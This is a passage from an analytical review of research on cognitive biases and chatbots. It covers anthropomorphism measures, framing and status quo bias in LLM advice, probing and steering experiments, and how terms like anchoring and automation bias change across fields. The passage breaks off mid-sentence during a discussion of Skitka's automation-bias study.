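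Questionnaires also differ in how they measure anthropomorphism. The simplest, in *Living with AI Companions* (2026), is a single question on whether chatbots seem more machine-like or more human-like. In *I am here for you* (2025), a study of adolescents, the score is the average of five ratings, one of which runs from "communicates poorly" to "communicates clearly". Changing only that rating from 1 to 5 raises the score by 0.8 points, although it isn't a mistake to notice that a chatbot writes clearly. *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025) uses seven statements that come closer to belief in a mind, for example that the agent has intentions, free will and desires. On a similar scale from 1 to 7 in *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), the average was 2.39, which the paper calls moderate although the midpoint is 4.

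Some researchers separate "mindless" from "mindful" anthropomorphism. *The Influence of Anthropomorphic Cues on Patients' Perceived Anthropomorphism* reports that they associate the mindless kind with ratings such as "likeable" and "friendly", and the mindful kind with ratings such as "conscious" and "lifelike". The distinction is useful, but calling a chatbot friendly may not attribute human qualities to it any more than calling a website friendly does.

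*A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent survey of definitions and covers chatbots based on LLMs. A scoping review maps what a field has published without grading the quality of the studies. Ferrario and colleagues searched eight databases and repositories in October 2025, found 910 records and kept 22. Most of the definitions they found treat anthropomorphism as the attribution of human characteristics, mental states or emotions. Ferrario and colleagues distinguish this from anthropomorphic cues, such as names, voices and "I feel", which may invite the attribution.

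Despite agreeing on the definition, researchers study different aspects of anthropomorphism. Some look at whether users think a chatbot knows and understands things, others at whether users think it cares, and others at whether users give it a social role such as friend or therapist. Many of the papers cover only one of these. A person who sees a chatbot as an expert but not as a friend would therefore count as anthropomorphising it in one paper and not in another. Twelve of the 22 papers give no theory of why people anthropomorphise.

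Only six of the 22 papers in the review report empirical studies, so the review is better evidence that their concepts differ than that their results do. It also covers only papers with an ethical focus, which leaves out much of the experimental work on chatbots. The shared definition does not settle whether anthropomorphism is a bias, because an attribution of a human trait can be correct.

### Is the ascription false?

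Calling anthropomorphism an error requires knowing what the chatbot is like, and researchers disagree about that. An experimenter studying how framing affects a choice between two trains doesn't have this problem, because they only need to know that both descriptions state the same fact, not which train is better.

*AI and World Models* (2026) denies that LLMs have any beliefs, feelings, consciousness or intelligence. It attributes statements such as "I feel" to the training data. A model that has learned from human writing will produce such statements whether or not it feels anything, so they are poor evidence of a mind.

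*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) rejects both "LLMs think like humans" and "LLMs do not understand anything". It says current models have substantial functional understanding in bounded domains, shown by multistep reasoning and by applying what they have learned to new cases, but lack the body, continuous learning and stable internal state that would support human-like experience. Part of the dispute is about what "understanding" means. Accounts that *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) calls model-based hold that an LLM without a satisfactory internal model of the world lacks understanding, however good its answers are. Someone who defines understanding by performance would disagree without disputing any fact about the LLM.

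The answer therefore depends on the trait, as these invented examples show:

| What a user believes | How to check it | Is it an error? |
|---|---|---|
| "It remembers what I said last week" | Find out whether the system stores past chats | Yes for some chatbots, no for others |
| "It understands my tax question" | Change the details and see whether the answers stay right | Often not, if understanding means performance; disputed if it means more |
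| "It feels sorry for its mistake" | No agreed test | Probably, but not certainly |

Peters reports that most experts see little or no evidence of consciousness in any current chatbot. This gives the sceptics the stronger case, but it supports doubt better than flat denial. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also leaves open whether AI systems have the capacities people attribute to them, and argues that anthropomorphism can act as a "cognitive illusion" in some contexts.

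Judging whether people's confidence fits the evidence would avoid some of the difficulty. Someone who is 95% sure that a chatbot is conscious has gone beyond the evidence, even if the belief later turns out to be true. The same standard applies to people who are too sure that a chatbot lacks some trait. The philosophical paper *Anthropomorphism & Anthropectomy* uses "anthropectomy" for denying that animals have human qualities, typically without good reason. An experimenter who counts only attributions of human traits as errors will miss unjustified denials.

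### Is the error systematic?

The usual explanation for anthropomorphism is that people rely on a heuristic. *LLMorphism* (2026) suggests that people treat fluent, responsive language as a sign of a mind because, until recently, almost anything that could hold an open-ended conversation was a person. LLMs make this rule unreliable. On this account, anthropomorphism meets a requirement for a bias, since people err in a predictable direction, toward seeing more of a mind in a chatbot than it has.

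A false belief may still be reasonable. Peters describes a first-time user who knows little about AI, meets a chatbot that talks like a person and concludes that it is conscious. If the user changes their mind after learning how chatbots work, Peters counts the belief as unbiased. It becomes biased when wishes or habits of thought keep the user from revising it in response to evidence. A lonely user, for example, might dismiss every expert on the grounds that none of them knows the chatbot as well as the user does. To find this bias, researchers would have to measure belief before and after showing people good evidence, rather than rely on a single rating.

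Researchers can also test for systematic error without first deciding whether chatbots have minds, by changing something irrelevant to a trait and seeing whether people ascribe the trait differently. In a second experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues gave 2,400 people in six countries different versions of the same chatbot. The most human-like version had a human name and emoji, an informal and warm style, and varying reply speeds. The least human-like had a robot emoji and a neutral, factual style.

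People rated the human-like version 0.39 points more "humanlike" on the five-point scale. This was hardly a mistake, since that version did behave more like a person. But they also rated it higher on feelings, morality and having a soul, and a warmer style is poor evidence for any of these. The cues therefore seem to lead people to attribute some mental traits to the chatbot, unless the raters meant only that it wrote as if it had them. Ratings of consciousness, intelligence and competence did not differ significantly between the versions, and people entrusted both with almost the same amount in a game played for money. A four-minute chat about food may be too short and trivial to affect these measures, but months with a companion chatbot might affect them.

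Other findings favour the bias account. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that how researchers present LLMs changes which capacities people ascribe to them. The presentation doesn't alter the model, though participants may reasonably treat a researcher's description as information about it. A widely used theory by Epley and colleagues holds that people anthropomorphise more when they need company or want to explain something unpredictable. Loneliness is not evidence about chatbots, and if two people use the same chatbot and only the lonelier one thinks it has feelings, one of them must be wrong.

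In *Anthropomorphism as Cognitive Bias*, the philosopher Dacey (2016) argues that anthropomorphism can be a bias even when people do not overestimate a mind. Dacey writes about animals and treats anthropomorphism as the process of interpreting an animal's behaviour as one would a person's, which often but not always leads to errors. Dacey's example is a 1961 photograph of Ham, a chimpanzee on the way to a space capsule, whose face seems to show excitement or pride but whose expression is a "fear grin" in chimpanzees. People who think Ham looks happy have misread the emotion without overestimating the animal's intelligence, because fear takes no less intelligence than happiness.

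A chatbot user could make the same kind of mistake by taking a slow reply as a sign of hesitation when the server is busy, or a short reply as a sign of annoyance when the company has limited the length of answers. These errors are predictable because the user interprets each cue as if it came from a person. An experimenter can also identify them by checking what caused the slow or short reply, without settling whether the chatbot is conscious. Of the forms of anthropomorphism considered here, this narrow one has the best claim to be a cognitive bias.

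### Can a chatbot correct it?

*The Efficacy of Conversational AI in Rectifying the Theory-of-Mind and Autonomy Biases* (Rządeczka et al., 2025) tested how well chatbots respond to users who show anthropomorphism and five other biases. It compared two therapy chatbots, Wysa and Youper, with three general models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, using five messages from a fictional patient for each bias. In one anthropomorphism message, the patient felt guilty about not using an old tablet and asked whether it was sad. A good reply would accept the guilt without suggesting that tablets have feelings.

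Two cognitive scientists scored each reply from 0 (potentially harmful) to 5 (excellent). A clinical psychologist then assessed the replies, and those assessments counted for half of the final score.

| Bias in the patient's message | Therapy chatbots | General models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | 2.78 | 3.72 |
| Overtrust (relying on the chatbot for major decisions) | 2.05 | 4.48 |
| Attribution (explaining behaviour by character, not circumstances) | 2.25 | 3.53 |
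| Illusion of control | 1.95 | 3.58 |
| Fundamental attribution error (doing so for others but not for oneself) | 2.04 | 4.25 |
| Just-world hypothesis (people get what they deserve) | 1.98 | 4.29 |

The general models did better on all six biases, with GPT-4 averaging 4.52 overall. Their lead was smallest for anthropomorphism, partly because Gemini Pro did poorly on it. It is also less certain than the paper suggests. There were only 10 replies from therapy chatbots and 15 from general models for each bias, but the published averages and test statistics fit 40 and 60 scores, so the analysis seems to have counted each reply four times. Counting each reply once and keeping the reported spread of scores, the difference of 0.94 has a standard error of about

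√(1.368²/10 + 1.316²/15) ≈ 0.55,

which makes it only 1.7 standard errors from zero. For overtrust the corresponding figure is about 3.7, so that result is much safer. The scorers agreed only moderately about anthropomorphism.

The comparison provides little evidence about today's therapy chatbots, because Wysa relied mainly on fixed rules and newer models have since replaced the three general ones. Rządeczka and colleagues expected therapy chatbots to improve once they adopted LLMs. Later research, such as the experiments by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, has focused more on users and design. Ferrario and colleagues found proposals for reducing human-like cues and for teaching users to resist them, but no tests of ways to reduce the cues.

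The tablet message is also an easy case, because nobody seriously disputes that tablets lack feelings, and a tablet doesn't write "I understand how you feel". A chatbot's answers about its own mind are harder to judge because the norm is unsettled. If the chatbot flatly denies having any understanding, a scorer who accepts *Six misconceptions about large language models* should give it a lower score.

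Most importantly, the study had no human participants. It measured the quality of chatbots' replies to scripted messages, not whether any user was biased or became less so. Rządeczka and colleagues acknowledge that an overly rational explanation may alienate people. Dacey gives a similar warning, based on experiments on racial bias. Telling people to avoid the bias could make it worse, while specific reminders that contradicted the stereotype helped. If that carries over to chatbots, telling users that a busy server caused a pause may work better than a general reminder that they are talking to a machine. To test this, an experimenter could give users one message or the other, then ask what they think the next pause means.

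## Cognitive biases ascribed to the chatbot itself

A chatbot that corrects its users' biases may still give answers that depend on irrelevant details. Researchers say that a language model shows a framing effect when its answers shift between two prompts that describe the same facts in different words, and anchoring when an irrelevant number in the prompt raises or lowers its estimate. Either effect can harm a user who reasons soundly but happens to word a question in a way that triggers it.

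Researchers were testing language models for human-like biases by 2022. In early studies cited in *CogBias*, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) found that the content of a logical argument affects models' reasoning much as it affects people's, Binz and Schulz (2023) gave GPT-3 a set of tasks from cognitive psychology, and Echterhoff and colleagues (2024) tested models for framing and anchoring. Hagendorff and colleagues (2023) reported that human-like intuitive errors had emerged in language models but disappeared in ChatGPT, which suggests that a result for one model may not hold for the next.

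### Testing one pair of prompts

Suppose a homeowner asks a chatbot whether to sue a builder over a leaking roof. One version of the prompt mentions "a 60% chance of winning" and the other "a 40% chance of not winning". An experimenter sends each version 50 times, each time in a new chat. The chatbot recommends suing 40 times after the first wording and 26 times after the second. The two rates should match under the norm of consistency, so the measured framing effect is 80% − 52% = 28 percentage points, about three times its standard error of 9.

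This improves on the two-group method because the same model can answer both versions, as a new chat with no stored memory contains no trace of the other version. However, all 100 replies concern one lawsuit. More repeats would make the result for that lawsuit more certain but would not show whether framing matters for mortgages or operations.

Other things can also make the answers differ, or hide a difference:

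| Pitfall | How it misleads | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | The model gives different answers to an identical prompt | Repeat each prompt and compare disagreement within and between versions |
| Sensitivity to wording | Any rewording changes the answer, not only a switch from gains to losses | Paraphrase each version without changing the frame |
| Option order | The model tends to pick whichever option comes first | Swap the order in half of the prompts |
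| Memorised problems | The model repeats the textbook answer, or the answer most people give | Write new problems |

Noise alone can look like a large effect. A chatbot that recommends suing 80% of the time, whatever the wording, will give different answers to the two versions in 32% of pairs (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

### The same odds, different advice

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, tested seven models on 240 invented scenarios about health, money, careers and legal claims. They wrote each scenario with a 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% chance of a good outcome, and worded each version as a gain, as a loss and neutrally, which made 2,880 prompts. The models answered yes, no or uncertain. Switching from gain to loss wording changed the answer in 32.4% of cases. The rate ranged from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-5 was close to the average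 at 33.4%.

Noise could in principle produce a rate like that. In a smaller test with three models, however, identical prompts got different answers in 7.1% of comparisons, while gain and loss versions got different answers in 34.3%. The changes also had a consistent direction, which noise would not produce. Of the 2,153 changes, 1,301 went from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording, and 681 went from "yes" to "uncertain". At least 92% of the changes therefore made the advice more discouraging when the prompt mentioned failure. Answers reversed between "yes" and "no" in only 0.6% of pairs.

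The effect was about as large when Zhang and colleagues rewrote the prompts in a conversational style (34.2%, versus 36.8% for the original templates), so it does not depend on one template. Stating both chances in every prompt cut the changes to 6.7%, about the level of noise. This is unsurprising, since the two prompts then contain the same information in much the same form, but users can apply this remedy themselves. Instructing the model to work out both probabilities and rely on them helped less, with changes remaining in 22.8% of cases.

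It is less clear that the shift is an error. A homeowner who writes about the chance of not winning may be more worried about losing than one who writes about the chance of winning, and a human adviser might reasonably respond to that. Zhang and colleagues accept that different advice can be justified when the prompt leaves out what the user wants, and most of their scenarios have no single right answer. The results show that the models are inconsistent, but not which answer is worse.

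### Advice that favours what already exists

Chatbots may also recommend a policy more readily if it is already in place. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) reports that models agreed to proceed with existing plans 70% of the time and with new ones 34% of the time. It announces a paper by Wynes, Shah and Milardović, *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, published in *Environmental Research Communications*.

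ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes how Wynes and colleagues tested six chatbots for status quo bias. In one pair of prompts, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advises against pausing them. When the pause is already policy and the staffer asks about repealing it, the chatbot advises keeping it. The researchers wrote 24 such dilemmas and varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100%, which gave 4,800 prompts per chatbot and 28,800 replies in total. Another AI model sorted the replies, and one of the researchers checked a sample by hand.

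ScholarPeer also reports that the odds of a recommendation to proceed were 7.5 times higher for existing plans. The two averages give a smaller ratio:

(0.70/0.30) / (0.34/0.66) ≈ 4.5.

The published figure probably comes from comparing versions of the same dilemma, which usually gives a larger odds ratio than pooled averages do. Chatbots were about twice as likely to say yes, and neither odds ratio means they were 7.5 times as likely.

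A habit of answering "no" could explain part of the gap. If the prompt about a new plan asks whether to adopt it and the prompt about an existing plan asks whether to repeal it, a model that answers "no" to both will seem to favour the status quo. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study in which models' moral advice depended on whether a question was framed as "yes" or "no", a bias that did not appear in people. But according to the University of Waterloo, the models were asked whether to proceed in both cases, and a habit of answering "no" would not produce a gap between two such questions. Reporting the results separately for each form of question would show whether the habit contributed to the gap.

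As in the experiments on people, there may be good reasons to keep what already exists. A chatbot that takes those reasons into account is not making a mistake, although it would have to give them a lot of weight to double its rate of agreement.

The result is also narrower than the university's headline. According to ScholarPeer, advice on recipes and home heating showed no strong sign of status quo bias. Chatbots were 4.1 times more likely to suggest an electric car to a user whose old car was electric, a finding the researchers call tentative. Such a user may already have a charger at home, so the advice could be good rather than biased.

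### When the user speaks first

Most tests give the model a single prompt, but in a real chat the user has usually written earlier messages. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, by Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, tests whether a user's biased message makes the model's next answer more biased. The researchers crossed nine biases in the user's message with nine in the model's answer, using 300 messages for each of the 81 combinations, or 24,300 prompts in total. They reversed the answer options in half of the cases to control for order.

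Each of eight models answered with no earlier message, after a neutral one and after a biased one. The neutral message makes it possible to split the effect in two:

total change = effect of any message + effect of its biased content.

The table gives the average size of the bias on a scale where 0 means none and 1 is the maximum.

| Model | No message | Neutral message | Biased message |
|---|---|---|---|
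| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.350 | 0.436 | 0.401 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.424 | 0.485 | 0.446 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 0.293 | 0.330 |
| GPT-4o | 0.378 | 0.397 | 0.378 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.467 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.367 | 0.414 | 0.407 |
| Phi-4 | 0.437 | 0.488 | 0.470 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.342 | 0.400 | 0.372 |

Measured bias was higher after a biased message than after no message in six of the eight models, but most of the increase came from having any message at all. For Llama 3.1 8B, a neutral message raised measured bias by 0.086 and the biased content lowered it by 0.035, for a net rise of 0.051. In five models, a biased message led to reliably less bias than a neutral one. Weerasekara and colleagues suggest that an openly biased message triggers resistance that the models learned in training. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

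The models also did not adopt the particular bias that the user showed. If they had, a message that showed anchoring should have increased anchoring more than other biases. For Llama 3.1 8B, the biased content changed the matching bias by −0.020 and the other biases by −0.026, a negligible difference, and the other models gave similar results. The effect depended on which bias was tested. The planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take, increased in all eight models, while anchoring hardly changed with the content of the message.

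The scoring leaves some doubt about what increased. The main formula compares the model's answers to a neutral and a bias-inducing version of the problem and gives a score between −1 and 1. Weerasekara and colleagues drop the minus sign before averaging, so a model that scores +0.4 on one problem and −0.4 on another averages 0.4, even though its errors have no consistent direction. An earlier message that only made the answers more erratic would therefore look like an increase in bias. The paper's appendix gives a different score, from 0 to 1, that would avoid this problem, but describes the two as equivalent.

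### Predicting what people will choose

A model that shares people's biases might help predict their choices. Pilli and Nallur tested this with the participants in their chatbot experiments. They gave each model a participant's demographic details and the chat so far, and had it answer the choice problem as that participant.

GPT-4.1 matched between 48% and 76% of individual choices, depending on the task, while a coin toss would match about half. It did best in the investment task, where about three-quarters of the participants seem to have chosen the same company, if we correct an apparent swap in the published choice rates. Always naming that company would therefore have done about as well. Adding the chat transcript raised accuracy from 62% to 76% in that task and from 47% to 63% in goal framing. But accuracy hardly changed when Pilli and Nallur replaced the participants' replies with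 random text, so GPT-4.1 made little use of what each person had written.

A model can fail to predict individuals and still reproduce the bias of a group. Pilli and Nallur checked whether each model showed a bias in the same cases as people did, across six tasks and two kinds of chat. With a prompt that said only "You are a participant in a research study", the models matched people in this many of the 12 cases:

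- GPT-4.1-mini: 10
- GPT-4.1: 9
- GPT-5-mini and the open model gpt-oss-120b: 8 each
- Qwen3: 7
- Llama 4: 5
- GPT-5: 4

People showed a significant bias in six of the 12 cases, so a model that was always biased, or never biased, would score 6. Tossing a coin for each case would score 9 or more about 7% of the time, and Pilli and Nallur tried seven models with three prompts each. The scoring also counts a model as wrong if it shows a bias that the human experiment was too small to detect. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that the GPT-4 models resemble people more than GPT-5 does.

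The effects differ much more clearly in size. The table gives Cohen's h after the simple chat, for people and for GPT-4.1 with two different instructions. Its maximum, about 3.14, would mean everyone chose an option in one version and nobody did in the other.

| Task | People | GPT-4.1 as "a participant" | GPT-4.1 told to be biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky-choice framing | 0.21 | 1.77 | 0.69 |
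| Attribute framing | 0.29 | 0.65 | 1.17 |
| Goal framing | 0.23 | 2.22 | 0.35 |
| Status quo: budget | 0.78 | 1.50 | 2.78 |
| Status quo: investment | 0.08 | 0.15 | 2.77 |
| Status quo: college jobs | 0.46 | 2.78 | 2.19 |

When GPT-4.1 played an ordinary participant, it exaggerated every effect. The simulated people were much more alike than real ones, partly because Pilli and Nallur used the model's least random setting. Option order may have contributed to the exaggeration in the college task, which lists the current job first. A model that always picked the first option would get the maximum score there. Such a habit is plausible, since three other models in *CogBias* picked the first option in 77% to 79% of opinion questions, compared with 37% expected by chance.

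### Reproducing a bias on request

The last column of the table shows the results when the prompt told GPT-4.1 to be "highly susceptible to cognitive biases" and named framing, status quo bias and anchoring. In the investment task, it then showed a very large status quo effect, although people had shown almost none. GPT-4.1 produced this bias on instruction. It has learned from text what status quo bias looks like and can imitate it when asked, whether or not its ordinary answers have the same fault. In their companion paper, Pilli and Nallur say they want to know whether models can represent biased people, not whether the models are biased.

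To show that a model has a bias, an experimenter should ask for its best answer without assigning a role or mentioning bias. Pilli and Nallur came closest to this when they gave GPT-4.1 the choice problems without asking it to imitate a participant. It still made biased choices. But they warn that it may have been matching patterns, because these problems are so common in existing datasets. Similarly, someone who has read many accounts of the college job problem may know which answer people give without being inclined to choose it.

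*Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) shows how readily models adopt a bias described in text they are given. The study measured loss aversion with a coefficient λ. At a λ of 1, equal losses and gains weigh the same, and at 2, a loss weighs as much as a gain twice its size. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 accepted or rejected a series of coin tosses, such as one that wins $6 or loses $5. GPT-4o had a λ of 1.09 when it was given no research. Its λ was 1.79 when it was given the abstract of a review that put people's λ at 1.96, and 1.04 when the abstract reported 1.07. Qwen's λ changed in the same direction but much less, with values of 1.17 and 1.05 for the same two abstracts.

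Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that research on biases can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, since models copy behaviour that the papers describe as a bias. However, the prompt told the models to answer "using only the information provided below", which was an abstract about how people treat losses. A model that follows this instruction can base its answer on little except how people behave. The comparison group got no such instruction, so part of the difference between the groups may come from models following the instruction.

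Their test of sample size avoids that problem. GPT-4o and Qwen were given a description of an invented experiment with either 10,583 participants or 43, in which people were either loss averse or the reverse. The models followed the reported behaviour about equally with both sample sizes. For GPT-4o, λ after the description of loss-averse people was 1.26 with the large sample and 1.22 with the small one. A careful reader would put less trust in a result from 43 people, so the models seem to have copied the result without taking the sample size into account.

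In another experiment, the models read that people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, two invented currencies of equal value. This shows only that people like more money, but the models then favoured Tenits. Yechiam and Tarabeih call the inference illogical. The inference is more defensible as a reading of the whole prompt, which began by saying that people treat the two currencies differently and offered the choices as examples. Gigerenzer made the same point about the Linda problem. A human comparison group would have shown whether people read the prompt the same way.

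### What happens inside the model

Answers alone can't show whether a bias comes from a stable feature of the model or from a superficial reaction to the prompt. *CogBias* looks inside two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, for signs of four families of bias:

- Judgement biases include anchoring and the sunk cost effect.
- Information-processing biases include preferring an item because of its place in a comparison.
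- Social biases appear in questions about people where the text does not give the answer and a stereotype suggests one.
- Response biases include picking the first option in a survey.

The social family would not normally count as cognitive bias, although guessing without evidence is an error of reasoning too.

The researchers used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity which kind of prompt the model received. Their first probe was more than 99% accurate, but they found that it was only detecting an extra instruction in one set of prompts. They then gave both sets an instruction of the same form, for example that similar past cases "often provide reliable indicators" of the future in one set, and that they "do not reliably predict" it in the other. The new probes were 97.8% accurate on average.

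The redesign reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the two instructions still use different words and a probe could succeed by detecting those words. The task also did not require distinguishing biased answers from unbiased ones. The probes therefore show that the models encode advice to trust or distrust a shortcut, but not where a bias is located. A probe trained on one model did no better than chance (49.7%) on the other, so there is no evidence that the models represent bias in the same way.

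Steering is a stronger kind of evidence because it changes the internal activity and observes the effect on the answers. The researchers took the average difference in activity between the two sets of prompts, v, and subtracted a multiple of it while the model was working:

new activity = old activity − α × v,

where α sets the strength. At the best settings, this reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%. For Qwen, steering against judgement biases also lowered scores on unrelated tests by 19 percentage points, while Llama lost less than one point on average.

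The control tests weaken the claim that v carries the bias. Pushing the model's activity in a random direction also reduced bias, and the chosen directions did only 1.6% better. A direction taken from one family of biases worked about as well on the others. If almost any disturbance makes biased answers less common, the experiment has not isolated anchoring or any other bias inside the model. Evidence for a mechanism specific to anchoring would require a change that reduced anchoring without affecting the other biases or the model's general ability.

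### What "cognitive" commits us to

On the weaker reading, a "cognitive bias" is a pattern of behaviour, so a model whose estimates follow irrelevant numbers shows anchoring, whatever the cause. The limitations section of *CogBias* adopts this reading. It attributes the models' patterns to statistical correlations in training text, and human patterns to evolution and limited mental resources. The usual definition of a bias as a systematic departure from a norm supports this reading, because it doesn't require a mind. Psychologists also identified anchoring in people from their answers, and still debate what causes it.

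On the stronger reading, the model makes the error for the same reason people do. Few researchers state this outright, but some comparisons imply it. The same *CogBias* paper likens judgement and information-processing biases to the errors of Kahneman's System 1, and the other two families to patterns that System 2 can override. The comparison is based on which biases responded to debiasing prompts and gentle steering. This is weak evidence that a model has two kinds of thinking, especially as random steering also worked.

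If people and models shared the mechanism behind these biases, remedies for people should carry over to models. The results so far are mixed. Debiasing prompts in *CogBias* greatly reduced the preference for the first option but made judgement biases slightly worse. Yechiam and Tarabeih had more success with a technique from research on people, in which GPT-4o answered all the coin tosses together instead of one at a time. The reported human behaviour then affected its choices only when the possible loss equalled the possible gain. But a remedy, such as a clearer question, can work on people and models for different reasons.

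Whether models and people share a mechanism also matters to anyone who wants to replace human participants with models. Pilli and Nallur warn that a model that only matches learned patterns may be a misleading substitute for people. It could reproduce a famous experiment but fail on a new one that has no published result to imitate.

Loss aversion is the hardest term to apply to a chatbot. A person who turns down an even chance of winning $6 or losing $5 could lose real money, and psychologists can ask how much the loss would hurt. GPT-4o has no money to lose, so when it turns down the same bet, it may be giving cautious advice, imitating a typical person or repeating a pattern from its training text. A loss-aversion coefficient (λ) of 1.79 is compatible with all three explanations.

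## How the definitions change from chatbots to AI systems in general

Like loss aversion, other terms can change meaning when researchers apply them to something new. Few chatbot experiments test a named bias, so writers on the subject often cite experiments on other AI systems, such as robots, autopilots, classifiers that label medical scans, and decision support systems that recommend treatments. Many of these experiments concern explainable AI, which gives reasons for its outputs. Results from other AI systems support a claim about chatbots only if the experiments measured the same bias, which they may not have done even if they used the same name.

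### One name, several definitions

Boonprakong and colleagues reviewed human-computer interaction research and found 99 terms for 92 biases. Papers used "bias", "effect" and "heuristic" interchangeably, as in "availability bias" and "availability heuristic". In 22 instances, a paper gave no clear definition of a bias it mentioned.

Writing "anchoring bias" instead of "anchoring effect" makes little difference. Confusing a heuristic with a bias matters more, because a heuristic is a shortcut and a bias is the error it can cause. Boonprakong and colleagues ask whether "mitigating" a bias means changing the bias itself or limiting its effects. Suppose people choose restaurants by their star ratings, and some ratings are inflated. A chatbot could hide the ratings, which stops people from using the shortcut, or correct them, which leaves the shortcut in place but removes the error.

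Merging terms can also introduce errors. The review lists "attraction effect" as a synonym for the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character. Psychologists normally use "attraction effect" for the unrelated decoy effect, in which adding a worse option makes a similar but better one more popular. Someone who used the list to collect studies would mix studies of the two.

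Papers adapt Nickerson's standard definition of confirmation bias to their own subjects. Boonprakong and colleagues quote one definition, by Rieger and colleagues, in which users select search results that confirm their beliefs and ignore competing possibilities. In another, by Naiseh and colleagues, people favour an AI's classification when it fits their beliefs and initial hypothesis. A doctor who suspects pneumonia shows the bias in Rieger's sense if she opens only articles that support that diagnosis, and in Naiseh's sense if she accepts an AI's label of "pneumonia" more readily than its label of "bronchitis". She could do either without the other. Accepting the "pneumonia" label more readily may not be an error, since a diagnosis that was already likely needs less evidence.

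The definition of anchoring has widened further. *Looking For Cognitive Bias In AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (De Brito Duarte and Campos, 2024) describes four kinds of anchor: the AI's suggestion, the user's own first estimate, a statement of the AI's accuracy, and an early impression of its accuracy. The paper cites an experiment in which people who learned an AI's accuracy trusted it less than people who didn't. But accuracy is relevant to trust, so someone who had assumed the AI was always right should trust it less after learning that it is right 80% of the time.

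With definitions this broad, almost any response to advice can have the name of a bias. De Brito Duarte and Campos use these:

- The AI gives its suggestion first and the user follows it: anchoring.
- The user decides first, the AI agrees, and the user accepts this at once: confirmation bias.
- The user decides first, the AI disagrees, and the user keeps their own answer: anchoring, or algorithm aversion.

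In the remaining case, the user switches to the AI's answer, which can be labelled "automation bias". Yet in each case the user may have done the right thing. Gigerenzer complained that the label "representativeness" could fit almost any result after the fact, and the same complaint applies to these labels. They become informative only when an experimenter states beforehand how a person with good judgement would respond.

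### Who is biased, towards what, and by which norm

The table follows three terms from the field that first studied them to chatbots and then to other AI systems.

| Term | Setting | Who is biased | Towards what | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Psychology | Someone estimating a quantity | A number, even a random one | An uninformative number should not change the estimate |
| Anchoring | Chatbots | Someone rating a chatbot's replies | An example reply with a score of 100 | Unclear, because replies have no true score |
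| Anchoring | Explainable AI | Someone using the system repeatedly | An early impression of its accuracy | The same evidence in a different order should lead to the same trust |
| Confirmation bias | Psychology | Someone who holds a belief | Evidence that supports the belief | Evidence for and against should face the same scrutiny |
| Confirmation bias | Chatbots | Someone asking questions | Questions that favour their view | Questions should not lean towards one side |
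| Confirmation bias | Explainable AI | Someone judging a classification | Classifications that fit their first guess | Agreement should count for no more than the AI's accuracy warrants |
| Automation bias | Aviation | A pilot | An automated instruction, or the absence of a warning | The other instruments |
| Automation bias | Chatbots | Someone reading an answer | The chatbot's answer when it is wrong | The correct answer, if the user could have found it |
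| Automation bias | EU law | Someone overseeing a high-risk AI system | The system's output | Not stated |

Santhanam and colleagues connect the first two rows by defining anchoring loosely as relying on a single piece of information to make a decision. That definition would also cover someone who buys the cheapest kettle because they care only about price. Tversky and Kahneman's wheel experiment shows a more specific effect, in which a number that appears to be random influences people's estimates.

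The people who build AI systems can also be biased. In an example from *The Gold in Bias* (2026), a team developing a credit-scoring model assumes that age and income best predict whether people repay loans, and keeps assuming this after its own data point to recent payment history instead. *The Gold in Bias* calls this anchoring, but many psychologists would call it confirmation bias, because the "anchor" is a belief about what matters and the team ignores evidence against it. In *CBEval* (2024), the bias is in the language model itself, whose answer depends heavily on a number in the prompt. A reader who searches for "anchoring" and "AI" may therefore find papers about users, raters, developers and models, and a remedy for one group may not work for another.

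### Automation bias in the cockpit

Automation bias began with a fairly narrow definition. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots in highly automated cockpits and used the term for errors of omission and commission caused by using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an early test by Mosier and colleagues with a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly instructed pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning, although other cockpit indicators contradicted it. Of the pilots using it, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist, so the automated checklist accounts for 50 of the 75 percentage points.

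*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment with an unusually clear norm. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights, keeping a moving target centred while watching gauges and a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Skitka told this group that the aid sometimes made mistakes but that the gauges and other instruments were always right, so the participants knew which to believe when the aid and the instruments disagreed.

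Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six. Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18 of them. Participants with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%.

Even so, the aid improved overall performance, from 83.68 correct responses to 88.67. The benefit may have been larger than these figures suggest. The total for the group without the aid matches the sum of three parts:

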